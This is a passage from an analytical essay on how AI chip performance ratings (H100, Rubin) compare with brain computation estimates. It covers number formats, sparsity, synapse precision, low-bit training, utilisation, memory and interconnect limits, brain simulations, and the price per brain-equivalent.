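Few weights in an ordinary trained network are exactly zero, so to use the sparse speed, someone also has to prune the network to fit the pattern and check that it still works. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, a 2026 chip two generations after the H100, relaxes this requirement. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how Rubin skips values that are merely close to zero, throughout the main layers of a language model. Nvidia told the conference that most models need no changes or retraining. It showed benchmark scores close to the dense ones, and a pair of almost identical portraits that ServeTheHome called "just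 one handpicked data point". Dropping small nonzero values changes the answer slightly, so Rubin's sparse speed applies to an approximate calculation.

Halving the sparse rating doesn't give the dense one for Rubin either. Its FP4 rating is 50 petaFLOP/s sparse and 35 dense, so sparsity adds 43%.

### Rubin and the move to narrower formats

Rubin's ratings cover a much wider range than the H100's. Nvidia lists speeds from 50 petaFLOP/s in sparse FP4 down to 33 teraFLOP/s in FP64, a factor of about 1,500.

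| Number format | H100, dense (teraFLOP/s) | Rubin, dense (teraFLOP/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | not available | 35,000 | |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 times |
| BF16 | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0 times |
| FP32 | 67 | 130 | 1.9 times |
| FP64 | 34 | 33 | none |

Rubin's headline figure of 50,000 teraFLOP/s is about 50 times the H100's 989, but faster 16-bit arithmetic accounts for only a factor of 4. The remaining factor of about 12.5 comes from switching from BF16 to FP8 (4.4), switching from FP8 to FP4 (2), and sparsity (1.4).

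Even the factor of 4 mostly reflects a bigger chip. Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. It has 336 billion transistors (SiliconANGLE, 2026), 4.2 times the H100's 80 billion, and its 16-bit speed per transistor is no better. The H100 itself gained from a narrower format. Nvidia attributed the H100's sixfold advantage over the A100 to 22% more processing blocks, tensor cores twice as fast, clocks about 1.3 times as fast, and a doubling from FP8.

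A chip runs a narrow format quickly only if its designers build circuits for it. Tom's Hardware lists Rubin at 250 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, about an eighth of the H100's dense rate, although both chips handle 8-bit floating-point numbers very quickly.

The choice of number format can decide whether a data centre reaches a given estimate of the brain's computation. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s in sparse FP4 and 1.4 × 10^21 in dense FP4. Both exceed 10^21, which Carlsmith thinks is over 90% likely to be enough. The same site falls short in FP8, at 7 × 10^20, and in BF16, at 1.6 × 10^20.

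### A rack with the wrong label

Professional writing about chips also mixes up the formats. 卜's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, summarises a June 2026 note by the brokerage Bernstein. The article lists a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 2,520 petaFLOP/s in FP8, twice Nvidia's own dense FP8 figure of 1,260. The 2,520 matches Nvidia's dense FP4 rating, but it could also come from doubling the FP8 rating for sparsity.

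The article estimates that a gigawatt of power can supply 3,557 racks and gives their combined speed as about 8,960 exaFLOP/s, which is 3,557 × 2,520 petaFLOP/s. Here it labels the format "FP16 sparse", which differs from its earlier labels for the same per-rack figure. At Nvidia's dense 16-bit rating of 288 petaFLOP/s per rack, the total would be about 1,020 exaFLOP/s. The article's total is nearly nine times higher.

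The article's main comparison may still be right. It rates a rack of the previous generation, Blackwell, at 720 petaFLOP/s, which makes a Rubin rack 3.5 times as fast. SiliconANGLE puts a single Blackwell chip at up to 10 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, so a rack of 72 would also reach 720. If both rack figures are really 4-bit ratings, the ratio is correct however they are labelled. A comparison with the brain does depend on the format, because the brain figure comes from a separate source. One Rubin rack supplies 2,520, 1,260 or 288 brain-equivalents, depending on which format is used.

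### How many bits a synapse stores

Neither Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s nor the other brain estimates include a bit width. The fair chip rating to compare them with is the one for the narrowest number format that would still let a system do the brain's tasks. Nobody has built such a system, so we have to infer the format from the precision of the brain's own parts and from existing AI systems.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how finely the brain adjusts a synapse's strength. They used the size of the spine that carries the synapse as a measure of strength, because the two correlate strongly. In electron-microscope reconstructions of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, they looked for pairs of synapses that one axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, had made on the same dendrite. The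 two synapses in a pair have experienced the same signals on both sides, so they would be the same size if the brain adjusted strengths perfectly.

They found 17 such pairs, and the two spines in a pair typically differed from their average volume by about 8%. When an axon contacted two different dendrites, the spine sizes matched no better than those of randomly chosen spines. Spine volumes overall ranged over a factor of 60. With an error of 8%, about 26 sizes fit in that range if an observer must be able to tell each size from its neighbours 69% of the time. Storing one of 26 values takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Because the error is a constant percentage, the sizes are spaced like floating-point numbers, with wider gaps between larger values.

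Seventeen pairs is a small sample, and another method gives a lower estimate of the information. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammalian brains, or 4 to 10 distinguishable states. A single spike transmits a synapse's strength even less precisely, because synapses often fail to respond. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten would need to average across 1,306 spikes for 8% precision. At one spike a second, that would take about 22 minutes.

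So stored weights of 4 or 5 bits look sufficient, if a synapse's strength is all that matters about it. But a neuron combines thousands of inputs, and the total may need to be more precise than any one of them. AI chips can multiply low-precision numbers and add up the products in a higher-precision format. Rubin's FP4 rating already assumes this mixed arithmetic, so it allows for low-precision synapses with more precise sums.

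### Training in eight and four bits

Many developers already train large language models in FP8. Training in four bits is harder because, apart from its sign, an FP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, extends this range by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises the storage to 4.5 bits per number. Another 32-bit factor applies to the whole matrix.

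For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, using the 4-bit format NVFP4, and trained a second copy using the 8-bit format FP8. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding tests, the 4-bit model scored 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%. Nvidia suspects the gap in coding scores is partly noise.

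Later methods have reduced the extra loss. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a trillion tokens each and compared them with BF16 versions. The loss was less than 1.2% higher for the model with 8 billion parameters and less than 0.81% higher for the one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares ten ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit arithmetic. The extra loss depends heavily on the method, ranging from 0.87% to 6.53%.

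Nobody in these experiments did all the arithmetic in 4 bits. Nvidia kept 16% of the model's linear layers, which do most of the matrix multiplication, in BF16. It used 16 or 32 bits for several other parts and kept the main copy of the weights in 32 bits. When it put every linear layer in FP4, training failed. Agrusa and colleagues had the same problem with their 8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens. They also found that short trials are unreliable because weaker methods often look better at first, and the ranking stabilizes only after more than 150 billion tokens.

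The layers that stay in BF16 slow the chip disproportionately. Suppose a Rubin chip does 84% of its arithmetic at the dense FP4 rating of 35 petaFLOP/s and 16% at the BF16 rating of 4 petaFLOP/s. Each petaFLOP then takes an average of 0.84 ÷ 35 + 0.16 ÷ 4 = 0.064 seconds, so the average rate is about 15.6 petaFLOP/s. That is slower than running everything in FP8, which is rated at 17.5 petaFLOP/s. Nvidia also suggests using FP8 instead of BF16 for the sensitive layers, which would raise the average to about 30 petaFLOP/s.

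### The best precision for a fixed budget

A small extra loss might still be worth accepting if the cheaper arithmetic pays for a larger model. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a formula to 465 training runs to find the best trade. They treat low precision as if it shrank the model. A model with *N* parameters that uses *P* bits performs like a full-precision model with

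*N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ))^3

parameters, where γ is a constant they estimate from the runs. The cube is there because they reduce precision in three places: the weights, the signals between layers, and the stored results that the model uses to refer back to earlier text. They assume that the cost of training is proportional to *P*. Cutting bits therefore saves money but also wastes some of the model, and the best compromise is 7 to 8 bits at any budget. Below 4 bits, the model would have to be more than four times larger to make up for the damage. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) puts the best value for money at 4 to 8 bits over a broad range of budgets.

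Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* that the budget does matter, because some rounding error remains however large the model or the dataset. Their simplest example is a single weight whose ideal value is 1/4 but which the computer must round to 0 or 1. Training keeps pushing the weight back and forth across the rounding boundary, so the rounded value cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0 forever. As the budget grows, other errors shrink and this one remains, so it becomes worthwhile to use more bits.

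If 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit arithmetic is 1.8 times as fast, then under Kim and colleagues' formula, using 8 bits throughout is the better choice once training compute exceeds about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run used far more than that, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. But Kim and colleagues fitted the formula to their own models, which had at most 0.9 billion parameters and were trained on at most 36 billion tokens, so the threshold is some 250 times the compute of their largest runs.

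Another of their results is more relevant to the brain comparison, which is about running a system. Training includes a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, which is more sensitive to rounding. In a 430-million-parameter model, using 4-bit arithmetic only in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.94% to 1.22%, while using it only in the backward pass raised the loss by 0.32% to 0.72%. Rounding a model after training also does harm, and Kumar and colleagues found that the harm grows with the amount of training data.

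All this evidence comes from language models, and losses of about 1% are weak evidence about abilities the models don't have yet. Still, none of these results suggests that matching the brain would require 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and several suggest that 8 bits would be enough for most of the arithmetic.

### Counting bits as well as operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number so that it doesn't have to choose a format. The result, called Total Processing Performance, is in bit-operations per second. Doubling the speed by halving the number of bits doesn't count as progress on this measure. For the H100, 989 teraFLOP/s × 16 bits and 1,979 teraFLOP/s × 8 bits both come to 1.6 × 10^16.

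The measure works well for comparing chips with one another. Rubin comes to 1.4 × 10^17 in both dense FP4 and dense FP8, or 8.8 times the H100, which is a more sensible figure than fifty. But the measure doesn't remove all the variation between formats. Rubin comes to only 6.4 × 10^16 in BF16 and 2 × 10^15 in FP64, so anyone using the measure still has to choose which format to start from. Epoch AI also warns that its figures are based on peak ratings, which can differ greatly from what a chip achieves on a real task.

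No one has estimated the brain's computation in bit-operations, so switching to that unit can't settle the comparison. Converting the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s requires assuming a bit width. At 16 bits, the estimate becomes 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second, which one H100 matches. At 8 bits, it becomes 8 × 10^15, half of what an H100 can do.

### Choosing a format

For an existing system, the right rating is the dense one for the format it runs in, or a time-weighted average if it uses several. For a hypothetical system that matches the brain, dense FP8 is the best guess and dense BF16 is the cautious choice. Dense FP4 is defensible only as an optimistic case on chips that support it, because current methods still keep some layers at higher precision. A sparse rating is appropriate only once someone has shown that the system works without the weights that sparsity removes.

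| Choice of rating | Speed of one H100 (teraFLOP/s) | Brain-equivalents per H100 | H100s per brain-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse FP8 | 3,958 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Dense FP8 | 1,979 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Dense BF16 | 989 | 1.0 | 1 |
| FP32 | 67 | 0.07 | 15 |
| FP64 | 34 | 0.03 | 29 |

The commonly cited figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100 is its dense BF16 rating, so making the cautious choice still gives one brain per chip. Using the FP8 rating gives two brains per chip, a small change compared with the ten-thousandfold range of brain estimates that Carlsmith considers plausible.

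## From rated speed to delivered speed: utilisation, memory and communication

An H100 reaches its rated 989 teraFLOP/s only if every tensor core has numbers to multiply in every clock cycle. In practice, the cores spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. They would wait far longer on a program wired like a brain than on the language models that AI chips usually run.

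### Utilisation in training

For a language model, engineers calculate utilisation, the share of the peak rating that goes into useful work, from the number of tokens the model processes:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token when a model is running and 6 when it is training, plus a term for referring back to earlier text. A parameter is active if the model uses it for that token. Training takes three times as much arithmetic because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass.

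Utilisation is a stricter measure than a chip's own activity meter. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that when a chip is waiting for memory, its utilisation falls but the meter can still read high.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts utilisation in the training of leading language models at 40% to 70%. The small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) were within that range, averaging 558 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 56%, on 128 H100s. Several other published runs fall at or below the bottom of the range. Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 reached 38% to 43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady running and 18% on average for a model trained on Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

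Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks of weights. This saves arithmetic, but the chips have to send each token to wherever its blocks are stored. A B300 running at 21% of its rated speed still delivers more than an H100 does at 43%. The B300's dense BF16 rating is about 2,500 teraFLOP/s, and 21% of that is about 525 teraFLOP/s.

The utilisation percentage also depends on which peak speed it is measured against. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 teraFLOP/s per chip for the language model DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s. The run used FP8, and that speed is 19% of the chip's dense FP8 peak but 37% of its dense BF16 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the speed of 4-bit training by the BF16 peak, so its result can exceed 100%.

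Some of the gap between rated and delivered speed is arithmetic that the chip does but that isn't counted in its utilisation. To save memory, engineers often discard a network's intermediate results and calculate them again for the backward pass. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a model trained on 256 GB200 chips at 26% utilisation, or 33% with the repeated work included.

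Most of the remaining loss in speed comes from chips waiting, and it grows with the number of chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that exchanging data takes 10% to 15% of the time on 64 chips. Dividing a model's layers among four groups of chips leaves them idle for another 15% to 25% of the time, because each group has to wait for the one before it. On a 512-chip cluster, assigning work to machines at random can make training two or three times slower, because the network gets congested.

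### Why a chip waits for memory

An H100 has 80 GB of memory and can read it at 3.35 terabytes per second. In FP8, its tensor cores can do 1,979 trillion operations in the same second. To keep them busy, the program must do about 590 FLOP with each byte it fetches. If it does less, memory sets the speed:

delivered FLOP/s = bandwidth × FLOP per byte fetched.

When a language model answers one user, the chip fetches every active weight from memory for each token and uses it once, in one multiplication and one addition. With one-byte weights, that is 2 FLOP per byte. The H100's memory supplies 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second, so the chip delivers 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 0.3% of its dense FP8 rating. At that rate, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights produces about 48 tokens a second.

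Other users' requests can share the same fetch. If the chip works on 100 conversations at once, it reads each weight once and uses it 100 times.

| Users served together | FLOP per byte | Delivered FLOP/s | Share of dense FP8 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.7 × 10^12 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 × 10^13 | 3% |
| 100 | 200 | 6.7 × 10^14 | 34% |
| 295 | 590 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 100% |

The table leaves out the key-value cache, the data stored for each conversation, which users cannot share. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, the cache takes about 160 kilobytes per token at one byte per value. The weights fill 70 GB of the H100's memory, and the remaining 10 GB holds the cache for about 60 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. At that number of conversations, the chip reaches about 18% of its rated speed. Eight chips that share one copy of the weights have 570 GB left over, which is enough for thousands of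 such conversations, so arithmetic becomes the limit again.

Companies publish utilisation for training more often than for serving, but serving utilisation can be estimated from their throughput figures. The cloud company CoreWeave reports 33,000 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B on one instance of H200 chips. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If the instance has eight chips, as is usual, each delivers about 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 29% of its dense FP8 rating. The true share is higher, since the chips also do arithmetic to process the prompts. CoreWeave's H200s were 40% faster than its H100s. Both chips have the same arithmetic rating, but the H200 has 43% more bandwidth and much more memory, so memory probably limited the H100s.

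Large-scale serving thus recovers most of the loss, and training avoids it by processing thousands of tokens together. Both depend on using the same weights for all the tokens processed together. A company could run a thousand copies of one artificial worker this way. But if each copy learned from its own experience by changing its weights, as a brain changes its synapses, the chip would have to fetch each copy's weights separately.

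### Storing 10^14 synapses

Carlsmith's low estimate is 10^14 synapses. At one byte each, their strengths take up 100 terabytes, which fills the memory of 1,250 H100s. A single H100 was enough on FLOP/s alone. His high estimate of 10^15 synapses would require 12,500. Storing only the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues found would lower the 1,250 to about 730.

A program has to store which neurons each synapse connects, as well as the synapse's strength. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes 37 bits, more than the strength does. A regular wiring pattern would need less storage.

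Bandwidth is a looser limit than capacity if the program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one spike per synapse per second, it reads 10^14 bytes a second, which 30 H100s can supply. The 1,250 chips that hold the synapses could read all of them 42 times a second, so most of their bandwidth would go unused. An engineer might therefore keep the synapses in ordinary server memory, which is slower and cheaper, and buy far fewer AI chips. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would instead need 10^17 bytes a second, or about 30,000 H100s.

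### Cannell and Byrnes on what has to be stored

Byrnes's estimate of at most 10^14 FLOP/s led him to think that one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, could run a human-level system. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, objected that the card could not do this kind of arithmetic anywhere near its rated speed.

Cannell accepted 10^14 spikes through synapses per second as a median estimate, but objected that each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, so a matrix of all the possible connections is mostly zeros. A chip that multiplies the whole matrix spends most of its operations on those zeros. He put the matrix at 10^15 entries or more, and updating it 100 times a second takes at least 10^17 FLOP/s. A program could instead fetch only the connections in use, but then it needs about one byte from memory for every FLOP. That is 10^14 bytes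 a second, a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can read, so he concluded that the job would take 100 cards. His case is stronger if memory capacity is also counted, because 100 cards with 24 GB each hold only 2.4 terabytes, and storing one byte per synapse would take more than 4,000 cards.

Byrnes denies that the program needs 10^14 stored numbers. He guesses that counting synapses overstates the brain's storage capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Synapses do calculations as well as store information, so if a thousand calculations depend on the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it, while a chip can store the fact once and read it a thousand times. One working connection might also take ten neighbouring synapses on a dendrite, repeated in ten neighbouring minicolumns (groups of about 100 closely linked neurons in the cortex). If Byrnes is right, the program needs 0.1 to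 1 terabytes of memory instead of 100, and 2 to 13 H100s could hold it.

Cannell agrees that the brain probably contains much less than 10^14 bytes of information, but thinks this is irrelevant because compact storage requires extra computation. For example, a neural network can encode a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it uses all its weights to compute a single point. A tree or lookup table takes more space but reads only a few entries. He thinks the brain is a large, sparse version of a circuit that language models implement in a small, dense form.

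Byrnes answers that if that were so, the brain should need less arithmetic than a language model for similar work, but he estimates that it needs more. By his figures, two passes through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, take a tenth of the FLOP that the brain's language areas use in 0.3 seconds, and he thinks the two do a roughly comparable amount of thinking. His reply depends on that last judgement, and nobody knows how to measure the amount of thinking in either case.

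Later language models support each of them in part. Engineers have moved towards larger and sparser designs, as Cannell's principle would suggest. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses only 23 billion for each token. But its sparsity comes in large blocks that tensor cores can multiply densely, so it runs efficiently on the chip in a way that a copy of cortical wiring would not. At one byte per parameter, Beam takes up half a terabyte, 200 times less than the synapses would.

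A system with a few terabytes of weights that matched people across the brain's whole range of tasks, including learning on the job, would settle the argument in Byrnes's favour. Cannell's view would become more plausible if some human abilities, such as learning from a handful of examples, appeared only as models approached 10^14 parameters. Neuroscientists could also test for redundancy directly by simulating a well-mapped circuit and measuring how many synapses they can merge or remove before its behaviour changes. At present Byrnes has the better case on storage, since existing models do a great deal with under 1% as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but those models don't yet learn continuously as people do.

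### Moving signals between chips

Any system too large for one chip has to send data over links that are much slower than memory. In the H100 servers described in *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), each chip can exchange 450 GB a second in each direction with the others in its server, and 50 GB a second with other servers. Each chip's own memory supplies data at 3,350 GB a second.

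AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, first published in 2015, compares brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. The traversed edges per second (TEPS) benchmark builds a large random network of points joined by connections called edges, and measures how fast a computer can follow every edge outwards from a starting point. The arithmetic is trivial, so the result mostly reflects how fast the machine moves information. In the brain, the nearest equivalent of following an edge is a spike crossing a synapse. AI Impacts multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and gets 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

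The fastest computer in 2014 reached 2.3 × 10^13 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Nvidia has since reported 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS from 8,192 H100s, which is well inside the brain's estimated range. It is also about double the earlier Graph500 figure for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Nvidia's result works out to 5 × 10^10 TEPS per H100, so matching the brain would take between 360 and 13,000 H100s. Measured by peak FLOP/s instead, the same 8,192 chips are equivalent to about 8,000 brains.

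This comparison doesn't require knowing how many FLOP a spike is worth. But the benchmark network Nvidia used had 35 trillion edges, fewer than the brain has synapses, and its connections were random, which makes them hard to follow. Many of the brain's connections are local. A neuron's spike also goes to thousands of synapses at once, so a computer can send one message to a chip and deliver it to all the targets stored there. Both features should make a brain easier to simulate than its TEPS figure suggests.

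How much easier it is depends on how the neurons are laid out across the chips. Suppose 10^11 neurons each fire once a second and every chip has to receive every spike. If it takes 5 bytes to identify a neuron, each chip would receive 500 GB every second, ten times what its link to other servers can carry. The system would work only if the engineers placed neurons so that most spikes stayed near where they started.

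### Simulated brains

Neuroscientists have run programs of this kind on some of the world's largest computers.

A team led by the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku in 2025. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and tracks the voltage in each. One second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time.

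The largest recent run used a much simpler neuron model. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They don't say how many seconds of brain activity they simulated, so the run's slowdown is unknown. Human-scale runs go back to at least 2022, when a team simulated 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses on Fugaku, according to RIKEN, the institute that runs the machine.

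Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues ran a smaller network on Nvidia chips (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, 2025). *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives the figures for an older run on Japan's K computer.

| Simulated network | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large spiking network | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes of the K computer | 2,482 times |
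| Patches of 32 macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 V100 GPUs | 15 times |
| Whole mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | 32 times |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | not given |

The macaque run is the most direct test of the popular comparison. At about 10^14 FLOP/s each, the 32 V100s together match about three human brains, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. They simulated a network with a four-thousandth as many synapses as a human brain, assuming the brain has 10^14, and ran it 15 times slower than real time. The run used 32 chips partly because each had only enough memory for one of the network's 32 areas. Golosio and colleagues identify the exchange of spikes between machines as the main bottleneck for networks of simple neurons like these.

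LineShine shows how little of a computer's arithmetic capacity such a program can use. The human-scale simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak of the nodes it used. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) reports that the machine sustained 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard supercomputer benchmark, which consists mostly of dense matrix arithmetic. That is about 80% of the machine's peak.

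The program does very little arithmetic each time it looks up a synapse. Its messages average 357 bytes, while the network needs several thousand bytes per message to approach full speed. Feng and colleagues grouped messages and used the natural delay between a spike's departure and its arrival to send some early. This made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than standard methods, so the 1% already reflects a good deal of optimisation.

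Memory was just as demanding. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes with 576 GB each, or about 27 bytes per synapse. Golosio and colleagues' largest runs put 2.5 billion synapses on a GPU with 64 GB, about 25 bytes for each. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would fill more than 30,000 H100s. In a smaller test, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 22% by using a more compact index and generating each synapse from a random-number formula whenever a spike arrived, instead of storing it. The formula works because their synapses have random strengths that never change, but no such formula can reproduce a brain's synapses, which hold what the brain has learned.

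The mouse run also gives an independent estimate of how much computation a detailed simulation needs. Feng and colleagues report an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The simulation ran at a thirty-second of real speed, so running it in real time would take 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. That is close to the 2 × 10^10 per neuron of the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues fitted to a single cell. At the mouse run's figure per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is near the range of the emulation estimates and far above Carlsmith's.

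These simulations are better evidence about emulating a brain than about building AI. They are slow largely because they copy the brain's wiring, whereas AI engineers can choose programs that suit the chip, and they choose large dense matrices. The simulations also perform no tasks, so they cannot show how much of the copied detail a task needs. The human-scale model reproduces resting activity, and neither it nor the mouse cortex model can learn. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the mouse run showed such a simulation is technically feasible, but that making it biologically realistic would take far more experimental data and modelling work.

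### The number of H100s after these corrections

The correction to the one-chip figure depends on which resource runs out first, and that depends on how closely the program resembles a brain.

| Limit | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Peak dense BF16 rating | 1 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s at 21% to 56% utilisation | 2 to 5 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s when each one-byte weight is used once per fetch | 150 |
| Memory for 10^14 synapses at 1 byte each | 1,250 |
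| AI Impacts' range for traversed edges | 360 to 13,000 |
| Memory for 10^14 synapses at 25 to 27 bytes each | more than 30,000 |

For AI that engineers design around the chip and serve to many users at once, 2 to 5 H100s per brain-equivalent is a fair correction. A single system that learns continuously and doesn't share its weights could need about 150 for the same arithmetic. The figures in the thousands apply only if the program has to keep something close to the brain's full set of connections.

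## Pricing a brain-equivalent

The popular claim prices the brain's computation at $30,000, the price of one H100. That covers only the card, which also needs a server, power and a workload to run. The calculation could instead use the price of a whole server, the hourly rental rate or, for a company that designs its own chips, roughly what they cost to make. The highest of these prices is several times the lowest for the same amount of computation.

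### What an H100 costs

Nvidia does not publish a standard price for the H100, so Epoch AI estimates one from scattered reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. In September 2024 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the price at $20,000 to $23,000 after recent cuts. For its price trend, Epoch AI uses $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025. Small buyers may pay more. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, found single cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026.

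The cost of a brain-equivalent is the price of the chip divided by the petaFLOP/s it delivers. At $26,000 and 40% utilisation in BF16, that is

$26,000 ÷ (0.989 × 0.4) ≈ $66,000.

| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Dense FP8 peak | Dense BF16 peak | BF16 at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $130 | $260 | $660 |
| 10^15 | $13,000 | $26,000 | $66,000 |
| 10^17 | $1.3 million | $2.6 million | $6.6 million |

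The price of a brain-equivalent varies fivefold across the columns and 10,000-fold down the rows, so the exact price of the card makes little difference to the conclusion.

The prices in the table cover only the card. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that an eight-chip H100 server cost about $34,000 per chip, of which the chip itself was $24,000. At $34,000 per chip, a brain-equivalent at 40% utilisation costs $86,000. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the largest cloud companies paid less, at $190,000 per server. That is about $24,000 per chip including the rest of the server, which lowers the cost of a brain-equivalent to $60,000.

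Chips cost far less to make than to buy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia spends about $6,400 to make a B200, a chip from the Blackwell generation, which came between the H100 and Rubin. Huang has put its price at $30,000 to $40,000. The B200 is rated at about 2,250 teraFLOP/s in dense BF16, so a brain-equivalent at peak costs about $2,800 to make and $13,000 to $18,000 to buy.

Google and Amazon avoid much of that markup by designing their own chips and paying partners to produce them. Google's TPU v6e supplies 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, or $4,400 per brain-equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI warns that an outside customer would probably pay more. The production figures help in judging how far prices could fall if Nvidia faced stronger competition, but someone who wants to run a brain-sized program today has to pay the market price.

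### The price of Rubin

Analysts at Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that Nvidia's Rubin chip sells for $55,000. At the chip's dense ratings, that price works out to $3,100 per brain-equivalent in FP8 and $13,800 in BF16. A dollar spent on Rubin buys 4.2 times as much FP8 computing as a dollar spent on an H100 at $26,000, but only 1.9 times as much BF16 computing.

Even those gains are overstated, because Bernstein's chip price excludes high-bandwidth memory, which it lists separately at about $15,000 a chip, while the H100's price includes it. Bernstein puts a complete rack of 72 chips at $9.1 million, or $126,000 per chip. The chips account for less than half of the rack's price, memory and storage for about $3.2 million, and networking for about $1.3 million.

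| Price used | H100, FP8 | Rubin, FP8 | Gain | H100, BF16 | Rubin, BF16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, Rubin's memory left out | $13,100 | $3,100 | 4.2 times | $26,300 | $13,800 | 1.9 times |
| Chip with memory | $13,100 | $4,000 | 3.3 times | $26,300 | $17,500 | 1.5 times |
| Full server or rack (Bernstein) | $17,200 | $7,200 | 2.4 times | $34,400 | $31,600 | 1.1 times |
| Full server or rack (Bank of America) | $17,200 | $4,800 | 3.6 times | $34,400 | $20,800 | 1.7 times |

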